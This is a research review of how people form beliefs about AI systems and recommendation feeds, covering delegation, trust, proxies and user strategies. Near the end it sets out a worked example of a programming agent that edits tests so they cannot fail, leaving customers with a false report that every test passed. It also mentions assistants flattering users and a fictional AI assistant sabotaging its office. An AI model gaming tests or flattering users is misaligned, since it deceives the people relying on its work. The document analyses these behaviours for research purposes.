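Because the loss grows with the square of the bias, someone who anticipates 15% of the AI's bias expects only about 2% of the loss it causes. In this example, correcting either error would be enough for her to rightly keep the decision. She would expect a loss of 1.02 without self-projection and 1.36 without anthropomorphic projection.

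The model also implies that a better-aligned AI can leave such people worse off. Take someone with exactly average preferences and r = 0.15, who loses 1 by giving her usual amount and would lose more by researching charities. Suppose an AI's choices are always too high by 7. She expects a loss of (0.15 × 7)², or about 1.10, so she doesn't delegate, and loses 1. The developer then reduces the bias to 6. Now she expects a loss of 0.81 and delegates, but her actual loss is 6², or 36.

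The AI improved just enough for her to trust it, but it was still far worse than her usual choice, so the improvement left her worse off. This couldn't happen to someone who judged the AI correctly, or to someone who delegated the same decisions before and after the improvement, because that person would only benefit. Further improvements would reduce her loss, but she would be better off without the AI until its bias fell below 1.

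Self-projection can also leave someone with more unusual preferences better off than someone closer to the average. Suppose that an AI always does what the average person would want, ρ is 0.4, and deciding alone again means a loss of 1. Someone who differs from the average by 1.6 expects to lose 0.92 by delegating, so she delegates, but she actually loses 2.56. Someone who differs by 1.8 expects to lose 1.17 by delegating, so she decides for herself and loses only 1.

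These losses are illustrations, not estimates of what happens to real users. The model's user makes one decision, hands it over completely, and never sees the outcome. A real person would probably stop delegating after a loss of 36. The 289 American adults surveyed for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) often wanted an AI agent to do much of the work while a human kept some oversight or the final say. Such oversight would catch some bad choices, but it takes up some of the attention that delegating is supposed to save.

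The assumption that beliefs drive delegation has better support. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who believed more strongly that an AI would be right were much more likely to let it decide. Their knowledge of AI had no reliable effect.

### Generalizing from right and wrong answers

A person deciding whether to delegate must also judge what an assistant is good at. There is often a correct answer here, so her own preferences matter less. But people still seem to reason about an AI's abilities much as they would about a person's.

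Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize from one answer to another. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had done on a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks such as arithmetic, law and moral philosophy.

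For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. Wrong answers changed their minds more often than right ones did, and when a model failed an easy question, people expected less of it on harder ones. One participant reasoned that the model must have "a database of regular and already answered questions", the same theory nearly half of Americans chose in the Searchlight poll.

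This kind of generalization works badly when an AI's abilities don't go together the way a person's do. Llama-2 70B, an older model from Meta, correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality. People who saw this became more confident that it could identify which of two simple stories described something clearly morally wrong, but it couldn't.

The researchers then compared how well people would use eight models if they relied on a model only when they were confident enough in it. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 out of 1, when users needed to be only 50% sure of a right answer, but worst when they needed to be 99% sure because mistakes were very serious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people who see a capable model do well can become overconfident about the questions it still gets wrong.

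The high-stakes result is weaker than this conclusion suggests. At the 99% level, GPT-4 scored only slightly below the best model (0.379 versus 0.392). The researchers also estimated people's beliefs with a statistical model trained on the survey answers, and didn't observe anyone relying on GPT-4 for something important. In a small additional test with chemistry and logic questions, people judged other people's abilities more accurately than those of language models.

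*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) examines one reason for such errors, the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. But it was about as likely to fail an easy problem as a hard one.

Human difficulty hardly affected ChatGPT's performance, but participants expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder. For every 10 percentage points by which a problem's human failure rate rose, they lowered their estimate of a person's chance of solving it by 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by 3.2, about half as much. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

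Another experiment tested whether people could learn to overcome this problem. Participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a human or an AI, then saw whether the answer was right. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to assign the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

Many people instead decided that the AI was better and used it for everything. This makes sense if anyone who is better at hard problems is also better at easy ones, as is roughly true of people taking a mathematics test. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of people used it for everything. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. These percentages are imprecise because each group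 had fewer than 60 people, but they suggest that a human-like presentation makes projection worse.

Projection can also make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents some real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were bizarre. For example, a question about which car seat to buy might get an answer about where to install it or one about baby food. Of the participants who saw bizarre mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw more human mistakes.

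Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, despite bizarre mistakes that would be a bad sign in a human adviser. Only 1.3% of one group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the other (about 15) went on to use Dewey, so the effect on actual use is uncertain.

### Would newer models give the same results?

The AIs in these experiments are now old. A current model would get nearly all of the 414 mathematics problems right, which would leave little room for mistakes about which ones it can solve. People could still misjudge its preferences, because a more capable model doesn't automatically share its user's taste for risk.

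He and colleagues also tried their tasks on three other models of the time, and the results varied widely. Of 100 tokens, GPT-4o gave away 49, GPT-4o-mini 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. People's average prediction of 32 was almost exactly right for GPT-4o-mini, giving an accuracy score of 0.94. Across the nine tasks and three additional models, 5 of the 27 scores were above 0.5. The accuracy of anthropomorphic projection therefore depends partly on which model people are predicting, and a newer one might match their expectations better or worse.

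People's tendency to project their own preferences onto an assistant should depend less on which model is tested. If two people with different preferences each expect the same assistant to share their own, they can't both be right, whatever it chooses. Personalization complicates this because an assistant with information about its user may choose differently for her. In that case, He and colleagues argue, people would project whatever preferences the assistant still had no information about, but the researchers tested only an AI that treated everyone alike.

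The test also differed from most uses of an assistant today, because GPT-4o had to answer without first reasoning through the problem or asking the user anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, it had to reply with a single letter, so the labels on the two options may have affected the result. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes earlier research in which models' choices in games became more deterministic as the models grew more capable. This might make an assistant easier to predict for someone who has seen it make that kind of decision before, but it doesn't help someone who hasn't.

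The stakes were also small, and people might think harder about an assistant's likely choices if it were investing their savings instead of guessing for ten cents. But participants who took longer than the median time over a prediction projected their own preferences only slightly less than the rest, so thinking for longer doesn't seem to solve the problem alone. That comparison doesn't show what larger stakes would do.

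No one appears to have repeated He and colleagues' experiment with a model released in 2026. The closest study is Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.5 and repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4. Between February and April 2026, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. Each person then chose from 13 new pairs, and the researchers compared these choices with the ones Claude made when given the person's earlier choices and when given their instructions.

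Claude matched 74% of people's new choices when it had seen their earlier ones, 71% when it had instructions, and 65% when it knew nothing about the person, so personalization helped modestly. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from people choosing inconsistently between lotteries they find nearly equal. A standard economic model fitted to each person's earlier choices did about as well as Claude, at 75%, and Claude did much better on easy pairs than on hard ones.

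Participants also had to pick which version would act for them. Among those for whom the choice made a difference, 56% picked the version that matched them better, which is not reliably better than chance. Most picked the version they thought would do at least as well as the other, but they greatly overestimated the difference between the two and were often wrong about which was better. People therefore had trouble judging how well a fairly recent model would represent them, even after writing its instructions themselves. Nobody predicted Claude's individual choices, so this result doesn't measure anthropomorphic projection or self-projection.

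Different assistants may also use the same information differently. When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that this comes from differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models. A user who switches assistants could therefore get different choices from the same information.

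## Do beliefs about feeds carry over to more capable AI?

Suppose a woman decides that Facebook shows her infuriating posts because anger keeps her scrolling, and she later starts using ChatGPT. Her experience of Facebook could affect what she thinks of ChatGPT in three ways. She may suspect that OpenAI is also trying to capture her attention. She may expect ChatGPT to let her down because Facebook did. Or she may have learned the more general lesson that a system built to maximize one number can have results that even its builders didn't want.

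Each of these would lead her to ask for something different. If she suspects the company's motive, she may look for a company that makes its money another way. If she has lost faith in algorithms altogether, she may avoid AI. If she has understood the problem with proxies, she will want to know what OpenAI trained ChatGPT to maximize, and she would have reason to ask this even about a system whose faults don't make its maker any money.

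### Suspicion of the company

At least some people compare chatbots with social media. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, one Reddit user likened ChatGPT's flattery to the features of social networks, and others thought the offers at the end of its answers ("Would you like me to...") were meant to prolong the chat.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) also compares chatbots with products that hold people's attention by removing natural stopping points. A chatbot will discuss any topic for as long as the user likes, and each approving reply encourages another message. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes what some companion apps tell users who are about to leave. Some messages hold back information ("Before you go, I want to say one more thing"), while others seem designed to make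 the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you"). Users who suspect such an app of trying to keep them there may well be right.

But someone can suspect two companies of the same thing without one suspicion having led to the other. General distrust of large technology companies could produce both. A person who had never used a feed might still conclude that a chatbot flatters her to make money for its company, because she knows how businesses work. The Reddit user's comparison shows that people can reason from feeds to chatbots, but not how many do.

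Some indirect evidence suggests that people have an explanation ready to apply to new systems. Many of Popowski and colleagues' participants assumed that a feed ranked posts by engagement even when it didn't. However, they were judging an unfamiliar feed rather than an assistant. A better test would be to have half the participants read about how Facebook weighted reshares, then ask everyone what they thought a new chatbot's makers had trained it to do.

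### Distrust after a failure

Several experiments have tested whether one system's failure lowers people's opinion of others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm (or another person) doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

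The table shows average ratings from this study and four similar ones.

| Task and situation | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social Security, with a sample matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Checks for benefit fraud, with participants who had technical jobs or training | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
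| Unemployment benefits, after reading that the decision-makers have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, with a new sample | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Disability benefits, if the second algorithm only assists an official | 4.30 | – |

People expected another failure more strongly after an algorithm failed than after a person did. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are all alike. In a further study, participants rated how similar algorithms are to one another at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people. The gap in expected failures nearly vanished when participants read that the states' algorithms came from different contractors and had little in common. It also vanished when a human official would make the final decision. Knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question test, made no difference, but people who were uncomfortable with new technology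 generalized more.

Everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, so part of the gap could reflect a lower opinion of algorithms that participants already held. The researchers respond that a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after participants learned that the algorithms were different. This argument is reasonable, but the text about contractors came close to telling participants not to generalize.

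One assistant's moral failure can lower people's opinion of other assistants in the same way. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) wrote a story about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, who deliberately installs malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In their first experiment, with 720 Americans, the story made people think worse of chatbot assistants in general when the assistant was a chatbot, and of human assistants by a similar amount when it was a person.

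The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked participants to rate how likely AIs and humans in general were to act immorally. A misbehaving AI raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 out of 7, while a misbehaving human hardly changed the rating for humans (from 4.05 to 4.15). The researchers call this a double standard. But even after an AI misbehaved, participants rated AIs as less likely than humans to act immorally. People also already know a great deal about humans, so they learn little from one more bad example.

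People carry expectations about the same AI from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks, people whose estimate of it was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The paper also describes work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

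None of these experiments involved a feed. If Longoni and colleagues are right, distrust spreads between systems that people put in the same category, and many people may not think of a feed as AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports what 1,936 American adults said in March 2020 when asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Robots were the most common answer, from 554 people. Only 22 mentioned algorithms, and feeds were not among the common answers. People who now talk to chatbots every day would probably answer differently, but they might still not mention feeds.

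The failures in these experiments also differ from what people dislike about feeds. Kentucky's algorithm might miscalculate somebody's benefits, but a feed that shows a user infuriating posts may be doing what its maker built it to do. Someone can therefore lose confidence in an AI's competence without forming a view about its objective.

### The lesson about proxies

A person who has learned from feeds that proxies can go wrong should be able to apply the lesson to a system she has never used. If she heard that developers train an assistant on raters' approval, she might predict that it would flatter people. If she heard that they reward a programming agent whenever its code passes tests, she might wonder whether it would tamper with the tests. Researchers didn't ask people for predictions like these in any of the studies discussed so far, so those studies don't show how many people would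 get them right.

The closest evidence comes from people explaining faults they had already seen. For example, some participants in Milton and colleagues' workshops objected to how platforms measure engagement, and some Reddit users traced ChatGPT's flattery to human ratings. Predicting a fault is harder because the measure usually looks sensible until something goes wrong.

An example in the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates on explaining AI to the public, shows how easily the lesson can get lost. Health insurers use AI to decide which patients need extra care, based on each patient's past health care spending. Black families have historically had lower incomes and so have probably spent less, and the AI excludes Black patients from care they need.

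Even if the spending records in this case are accurate, spending is a poor proxy for need, just as watching a video to the end is a poor proxy for enjoying it. The institute presents the case as one of biased data. Somebody who concludes that the data was biased will ask for better data, which won't help as long as spending is used to measure need.

### Whom people blame when AI does harm

The FrameWorks research, which involved 8,255 Americans, also gives a reason to doubt that people's suspicion of social media companies extends to AI in general. The guide describes four "mindsets", or unstated assumptions that people reason from. One person can hold several at once, even if they conflict.

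- AI as innovation: technology exists to make life easier, so AI is basically good.
- AI versus humans: AI competes with people, takes their jobs and makes them lazy, and it works largely without them.
- AI as a consumer product: AI is a luxury, and the main social question is who can afford it.
- Bad actors, not rigged systems: AI is objective, so if it does harm, somebody must have misused it.

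People who reason in the last of these ways blame whoever is using the AI, not the technology, the company that made it or the market it came from. The FrameWorks Institute says they therefore want to control individual wrongdoers and underestimate the need to regulate the industry. They would be unlikely to demand better-aligned AI, because that demand depends on holding the developer responsible. "AI versus humans" thinking prevents the demand at an earlier step, since someone who thinks AI runs itself may not realize that anyone chose its objective.

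This finding and the Reddit users who accused OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to hook them may both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. FrameWorks studied how people think about AI as a whole, while the Reddit users were complaining about a particular product that had annoyed them. A person might well regard AI in general as a neutral tool and still think ChatGPT was designed to hook people. The Reddit users were also more interested in the subject than most people are.

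The findings are also older than the guide's date suggests. According to the methods supplement, the FrameWorks Institute surveyed 7,867 people between July 2022 and March 2023. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, so few respondents could have had much experience with it. The focus groups took place in August 2023 and the last interviews in August 2024, and people's views of AI companies could easily have changed since then. The guide also doesn't report how many people held each mindset.

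People did respond to messages about power. The surveys measured agreement that biased generative AI causes harm. Compared with people who read nothing, agreement rose by less than 2% among participants who read that AI "echoes" the biases of society, and by 6.5% among those who read a version adding that AI echoes the interests of powerful people. In interviews, messages about power led participants to suggest transparency and stricter regulation. People may therefore accept that powerful interests shape AI even if they don't raise the idea themselves. The surveys also asked about support for regulation and for political candidates, but the graphs that accompany the institute's recommendations only show changes in beliefs.

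### Fear of a takeover

The institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data but isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In its focus groups and interviews, some participants argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. The definition seemed to reassure them, and they began to describe AI as a technology that humans can control.

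The evidence for this is much weaker than you might expect from the total of 8,255 participants. None of the institute's survey questions mentioned a takeover. Only 36 people joined the focus groups and 100 gave interviews. The institute doesn't say how many of them feared a takeover or how many changed their minds, and it had no comparison group.

A pilot survey of 250 people found that reading a definition made them focus less on AI as sentient. But everyone read some definition and then answered the same questions again, so some may have been repeating what they had just read. When asked directly, only 21% said their understanding of AI had changed.

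Whether this reassurance is good depends partly on why people were afraid. Some apparently thought AI was becoming a conscious being. If the definition is right and it isn't, they have dropped a bad reason for worrying. They may also pay more attention to harms AI already causes, such as sending more police to neighbourhoods that have long been overpoliced. The definition also reminds people that humans choose what to use AI for, which talk of "AI versus humans" tends to hide.

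However, an AI doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous. A thermostat controls temperature without being conscious. Facebook's ranking formula wasn't conscious either, but it probably had effects the company didn't want. The usual argument for worrying about advanced AI is that a very capable system might pursue the wrong objective so effectively that people couldn't stop it. This argument may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on the system being conscious. Participants who reasoned that humans can control AI because it isn't conscious were therefore making an invalid inference.

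The definition therefore corrects one mistake but encourages another. The institute acknowledges a different drawback, that people may assume an AI without human feelings is objective and free of error. "Finding patterns in data" is also an odd description of an agent that books flights or rewrites software, even if the agent works by finding patterns.

A better message might be that AI isn't conscious but can still pursue its objective in ways its makers never intended. The institute tested dozens of messages, many about biased data, but none made this point.

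### Films, news and short videos

People also get their beliefs about AI from sources other than feeds. In the survey by Brewer and colleagues, 11% of people mentioned science fiction unprompted, most often the *Terminator* films. Another 13% described AI as frightening or out of control, and 56 people (about 3% of the sample) specifically mentioned a takeover or the end of the world.

Still, when the researchers questioned 1,205 of the same people again about six months later, watching science fiction didn't by itself predict any change in support for AI. But people who followed technology news nearly every day had moved about a third of a point further in AI's favour, on a five-point scale, than people who rarely followed it.

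Brewer and colleagues think this is because the news was mostly positive, with 55% of the coverage presenting AI as progress and 33% as a danger. But people who seek out technology news may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure.

The effect of science fiction seemed to depend on what else people did. Those who watched a lot of it became more favourable if they also followed the news, and less favourable if they often talked about technology. The news may have given people a hopeful way to interpret the films, and conversations a gloomier one. This was in 2020, and news about AI has changed so much since then that following it might now have the opposite effect.

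Short videos are a newer source of evidence. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* used AI models to sort about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026, which had more than two billion views in total. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that opposed it by three to one, and many of the videos embracing AI were just funny AI-generated clips.

| Topic | Share of anti-AI content, weighted by views |
|---|---|
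| Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Loss of jobs | 13% |
| General dislike of AI | 13% |
| Existential risk | 8% |
| Energy and data centres | 6% |

These figures measure what circulates, not what viewers believe. As a reader commented under the article, a video can get millions of views while its comment section fills with complaints about "AI slop". The three-to-one ratio may also depend partly on the researchers' choice of keywords, because they found the videos by searching for terms connected with positive or negative views of AI.

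The sources also overlap. Many of the popular videos about existential risk showed well-known figures, such as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, giving their views. One combined news of an Anthropic model with footage of Ultron, a robot villain from the *Avengers* films. People watch these videos in feeds, so a ranking formula that rewards engagement influences which ideas about AI they come across.

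None of these sources is likely to teach people much about proxies. Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, becomes sentient and tries to wipe out humanity, so the danger comes from a hostile mind rather than a badly chosen measure. No topic in the table covers what developers train AI to maximize. Someone who gets her ideas about AI from films and TikTok could be very worried about it and still have no reason to ask about its objective.

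### How far the comparison with feeds holds

Even if people apply what they know about feeds to other AI, they will only be right if the two are similar enough. An assistant that developers train on users' approval is fairly similar, since approval is a proxy, as engagement is. In both cases users produce the signal themselves, and the company may profit from the resulting fault, since people often like praise from an assistant as well as gossip in a feed.

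But approval differs from engagement. A short, correct answer may earn a high rating and end the conversation. A company that charges a flat monthly fee wants customers to renew, but a longer chat earns it nothing extra and adds to its computing bill. So "it tells me what I want to hear" may be a better guide to a general-purpose assistant than "it wants to keep me talking", which fits some companion apps better.

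The comparison is less helpful for an agent that developers train to complete tasks. Suppose a company gives a programming agent a reward of 1 whenever its program passes all the tests and 0 when it doesn't. The agent can try to repair the program, which works 60% of the time, or edit the tests so that they can't fail, which works 95% of the time. The average rewards are

repairing the program: 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60

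editing the tests: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

If the agent edits the tests during training, the higher reward will make it more likely to do so again. The company didn't intend this cheating when it chose the reward, and it has good reason to stop it because its customers are paying for software that works.

The lesson about proxies applies here just as it does to Facebook's reshares, but suspicion of the company's motive doesn't, because it leads people to expect faults that make money. This difference could help researchers find out what people have learned from feeds. They could ask people what the programming agent is likely to do, since a question about flattery can't distinguish the two beliefs. People who hold either one would expect a chatbot to flatter its users.

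People may also find it hard to imagine an AI doing harm that benefits none of its makers. Manoli and colleagues invented an example, an assistant that sabotages its own office to excuse its late work. About 18% of the people they recruited failed a question about whether the assistant was an AI or a human. The researchers suggest that some of them misunderstood the story because they had fixed ideas about what an AI can do.

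An agent can also harm people who have never used it, because it can send messages, spend money and change files, whereas a feed mostly chooses among posts that other people have written. Someone who dislikes a feed can close the app, but people who don't use an agent can't protect themselves from it by cancelling a subscription.

Finally, an agent's faults may be much harder to notice than a feed's. A user may notice that a feed keeps showing her videos that make her feel worse, but the programming agent's customer would see only a report that every test had passed.

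## Do these beliefs change what people choose and use?

In February 2016, many Twitter users protested against a ranking algorithm they had not yet seen. They could judge it only by their theories of how it worked, so researchers could compare those theories with the users' complaints.

### The protest against a ranked Twitter

After BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would stop showing tweets chronologically and let an algorithm rank them by relevance, users objected under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. In *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected 102,827 English-language tweets, excluding retweets, from the days that followed. They sorted about 10,000 by hand and used those to train a classifier to sort the rest. Of the hand-sorted tweets, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

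Only 23% of the hand-sorted tweets expressed any theory of what the algorithm would do.

| What the tweet assumed about the algorithm | Share of tweets with a theory |
|---|---|
| It would affect the timeline in some unspecified way | 33.5% |
| It would do away with the order of time | 30.7% |
| It would show what was already popular | 11.6% |
| It would show what Twitter wanted people to see | 11.5% |
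| It would guess what each user wanted to see | 7.8% |
| It would work like another platform, such as Facebook | 4.9% |

People with vague theories tended to express general anger, while those with more specific theories more often named something they would lose, such as live commentary on a match or quick news of an earthquake. In 69% of the tweets that included a theory and described the change as a way to make money, the user also assumed that the algorithm would show what Twitter wanted people to see.

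DeVito and colleagues suggest that knowing more about an algorithm may help people make complaints that a company can act on. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak because they took each person's theory of the algorithm and their complaint from the same short tweet. Someone who bothers to describe the algorithm will probably also describe her complaint more fully. A tweet calling the new ranking a cash grab would also tend to count as both a specific theory and a specific complaint. A better test would measure people's theories before they had anything to complain about.

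The protesters mostly wanted to keep something they liked, and few discussed what the new algorithm would maximize. Only 1.5% of the reactions were mainly about money. *#RIPINSTAGRAM* found that commercial interests were one of four main complaints when Instagram users protested against a similar change. The others were the power of algorithms, the loss of users' autonomy and the favouring of mainstream posts.

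Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, responded on 6 February, "We never planned to reorder timelines next week" (Okyle, 2016). A few days later, Twitter launched a milder, optional version that put the "best" tweets from accounts a person followed at the top. Refreshing the page brought back the normal timeline (Kokalitcheva, 2016). The Next Web (2016) reported that Twitter would soon turn the feature on by default, and by mid-March it had (Morris, 2016).

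The protesters were right about where Twitter was heading, although DeVito and colleagues call the BuzzFeed story false and Twitter did not reorder the whole timeline that month.

Twitter said only about 2% of users had opted out of its enhanced timeline. It also said people were tweeting, replying and liking more, which it took as "a sign that it improves people's experience", according to VentureBeat's *Twitter says its enhanced timeline is working*. Twitter was therefore using engagement as a proxy for satisfaction, even though some users had just said they were dissatisfied. VentureBeat pointed out that some people might not have noticed the change or might not have known they could opt out.

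The low opt-out rate doesn't show that the protesters changed their minds, either. Their tweets came from 71,171 accounts, less than 0.1% of Twitter's hundreds of millions of users, so every protester could have opted out without noticeably changing the rate.

Other protests have achieved more. DeVito and colleagues recall that when Facebook introduced its News Feed, the backlash made the company apologize and rework the feed before relaunching it. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a protest by 2,278 leaders of Reddit communities, who cut millions of readers off from large parts of the site and got the company to negotiate. It also cites research on Change.org petitions for better privacy, over 99% of which never reached the site's "victory" status. Unlike most people who sign petitions, the Reddit leaders could shut down something the company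 needed.

### Training a feed

Many users try to change their own feeds without involving the company. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Interviewees clicked on posts to get more like them and quickly skipped posts they disliked, expecting this to change their feeds. Some of these actions look identical to ordinary browsing, so a platform can't easily tell whether someone skipped a video out of boredom or to get more variety later.

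Unlike interviews, an experiment can establish that a belief about the algorithm causes this behaviour. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. Each person had two five-minute sessions, the first of which was a warm-up. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told another that it would give more weight to how long people listened to each song, and gave a third no such information. The player actually chose every song at random, so the groups differed only in what they believed.

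People who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked their listening time. Users therefore act on what they believe an algorithm learns from, and a sentence or two of information was enough to change their behaviour.

Cen and colleagues found that people told about listening time gave about three fewer ratings than those told nothing, although nobody had mentioned ratings to them. They seem to have worked out for themselves that ratings would now matter less. Cen and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that participants were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

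The researchers had promised half the participants personal recommendations at the end and told the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. The promise led people to rate about 3.6 more songs. If people respond to information about an algorithm only to improve their own recommendations, the information should have had a larger effect on the group that was promised them. The researchers found no clear sign of this, so some participants may just have been trying to be helpful.

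Cen and colleagues also asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% clearly described doing so, though this figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied a lot across ten attempts. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others used private browsing or kept several YouTube accounts so that a link from a friend wouldn't affect their recommendations.

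### Why a better feed can have the same objective

A user can improve her feed in this way while the platform keeps maximizing the same thing. In the toy example, when a reply had a weight of 10, the political argument ranked first with a score of 0.65, ahead of the holiday photo with 0.40.

Suppose the user is tired of arguments and stops replying to them, even when she is tempted. In response, the platform lowers its estimate of her chance of replying from 0.06 to 0.02. The argument's score falls to 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.25, and the photo moves to the top.

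She now has the feed she wanted, but she has only changed what the platform predicts about her, not how it uses those predictions. A reply still has a weight of 10, so the next user, who can't resist an argument, will still see the argument first. She must also keep resisting arguments herself, because a few lapses could raise the platform's estimate again.

A company may not learn that its users are unhappy. Cen and colleagues warn that a platform could test a new algorithm, see people click "like" more often, and conclude that they prefer it, when they are actually working harder to correct it. Users' folk theories can therefore make engagement a less reliable proxy for enjoyment, because people who know that a platform learns from their likes may click "like" to influence what it shows them.

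### When users act together

In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had interacted with a post, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports the survey but is mainly a mathematical study of campaigns to promote content that an algorithm neglects.

In one model, a platform estimates what people like from incomplete ratings, so it picks up only the strongest patterns. If most users like popular books and a few like niche ones, it may miss the minority's taste and recommend popular books to everyone. Majority users can correct this by rating a niche book above their true opinion of it. They have to raise the rating enough for the platform to detect the minority's taste, but not so much that it misclassifies them as minority users.

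When this works, the minority gets better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The platform also benefits, whether it wants accuracy or engagement, because the campaign increases both. Users who think they are resisting an engagement-maximizing platform may therefore be increasing its engagement. This result comes from a model, but Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign using data from the book site Goodreads. The campaign considerably improved recommendations for the readers it was meant to help, with little loss of overall accuracy.

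Pop music fans do this on a far larger scale. From 2021 to 2023, Xiao and colleagues followed 43 organizers from 12 Chinese fan clubs, each of whom managed a club with more than 100,000 followers. The organizers develop theories about how a platform ranks things and direct other fans to act on them, for example by pushing a topic up the trending list.

Fans have made platforms change their rules, though not in the way the fans wanted. In December 2020 the Chinese platform Weibo moved entertainment to a separate trending list, after fan campaigns had repeatedly crowded out the news. In 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting songs played on mute, which fans had been using to push their idols up the charts. Both companies were protecting their rankings from users who understood well how those rankings worked. The fans accepted the idea of ranking by popularity and wanted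 their idols to win.

### Buttons and settings

Platforms also provide controls that let users adjust a feed without training it by clicking and skipping. Most people in the British poll knew about buttons such as "not interested", but *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites research showing that people greatly underuse such controls, and that only a small fraction of users build their own feeds on platforms that let them.

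One reason is that users can't easily see whether a control has worked. Someone who taps "not interested" sees only that one post disappear. She may also have to tap the button many times to convey a general wish such as "fewer videos about gaming". People scrolling through short videos also rarely stop to think about what they would rather see.

Compass is a browser extension that is meant to solve these problems for YouTube Shorts. A user tells it what she wants to see more or less of, and it periodically prompts her about this as she scrolls. It then imitates the viewing behaviour of someone with those preferences, so that YouTube's algorithm learns from it, and also adds and removes videos directly. Barua and colleagues tested it for ten days with 15 people. Some had the full version, while others had a version that let them state preferences and adjust the feed but didn't prompt them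 to do so.

| Average result | Full version | Version without reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to stated preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

An average of 0.14 changes among about seven people means the whole group made about one change in ten days. They had agreed to test a tool for improving their feeds, but they hardly used it unless it prompted them. Low use of a control is therefore poor evidence that people like their feeds as they are.

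The other two results are less surprising, since the full version put suitable videos into the feed. They also provide little evidence about YouTube's own buttons, because Compass bypasses them. A trial with 15 people can't show how many users would put up with the reminders for a year.

### People prefer assistants that agree with them

Users who want a less sycophantic assistant can switch to another or ask theirs to be more critical. But people tend to prefer agreeable assistants when researchers let them compare.

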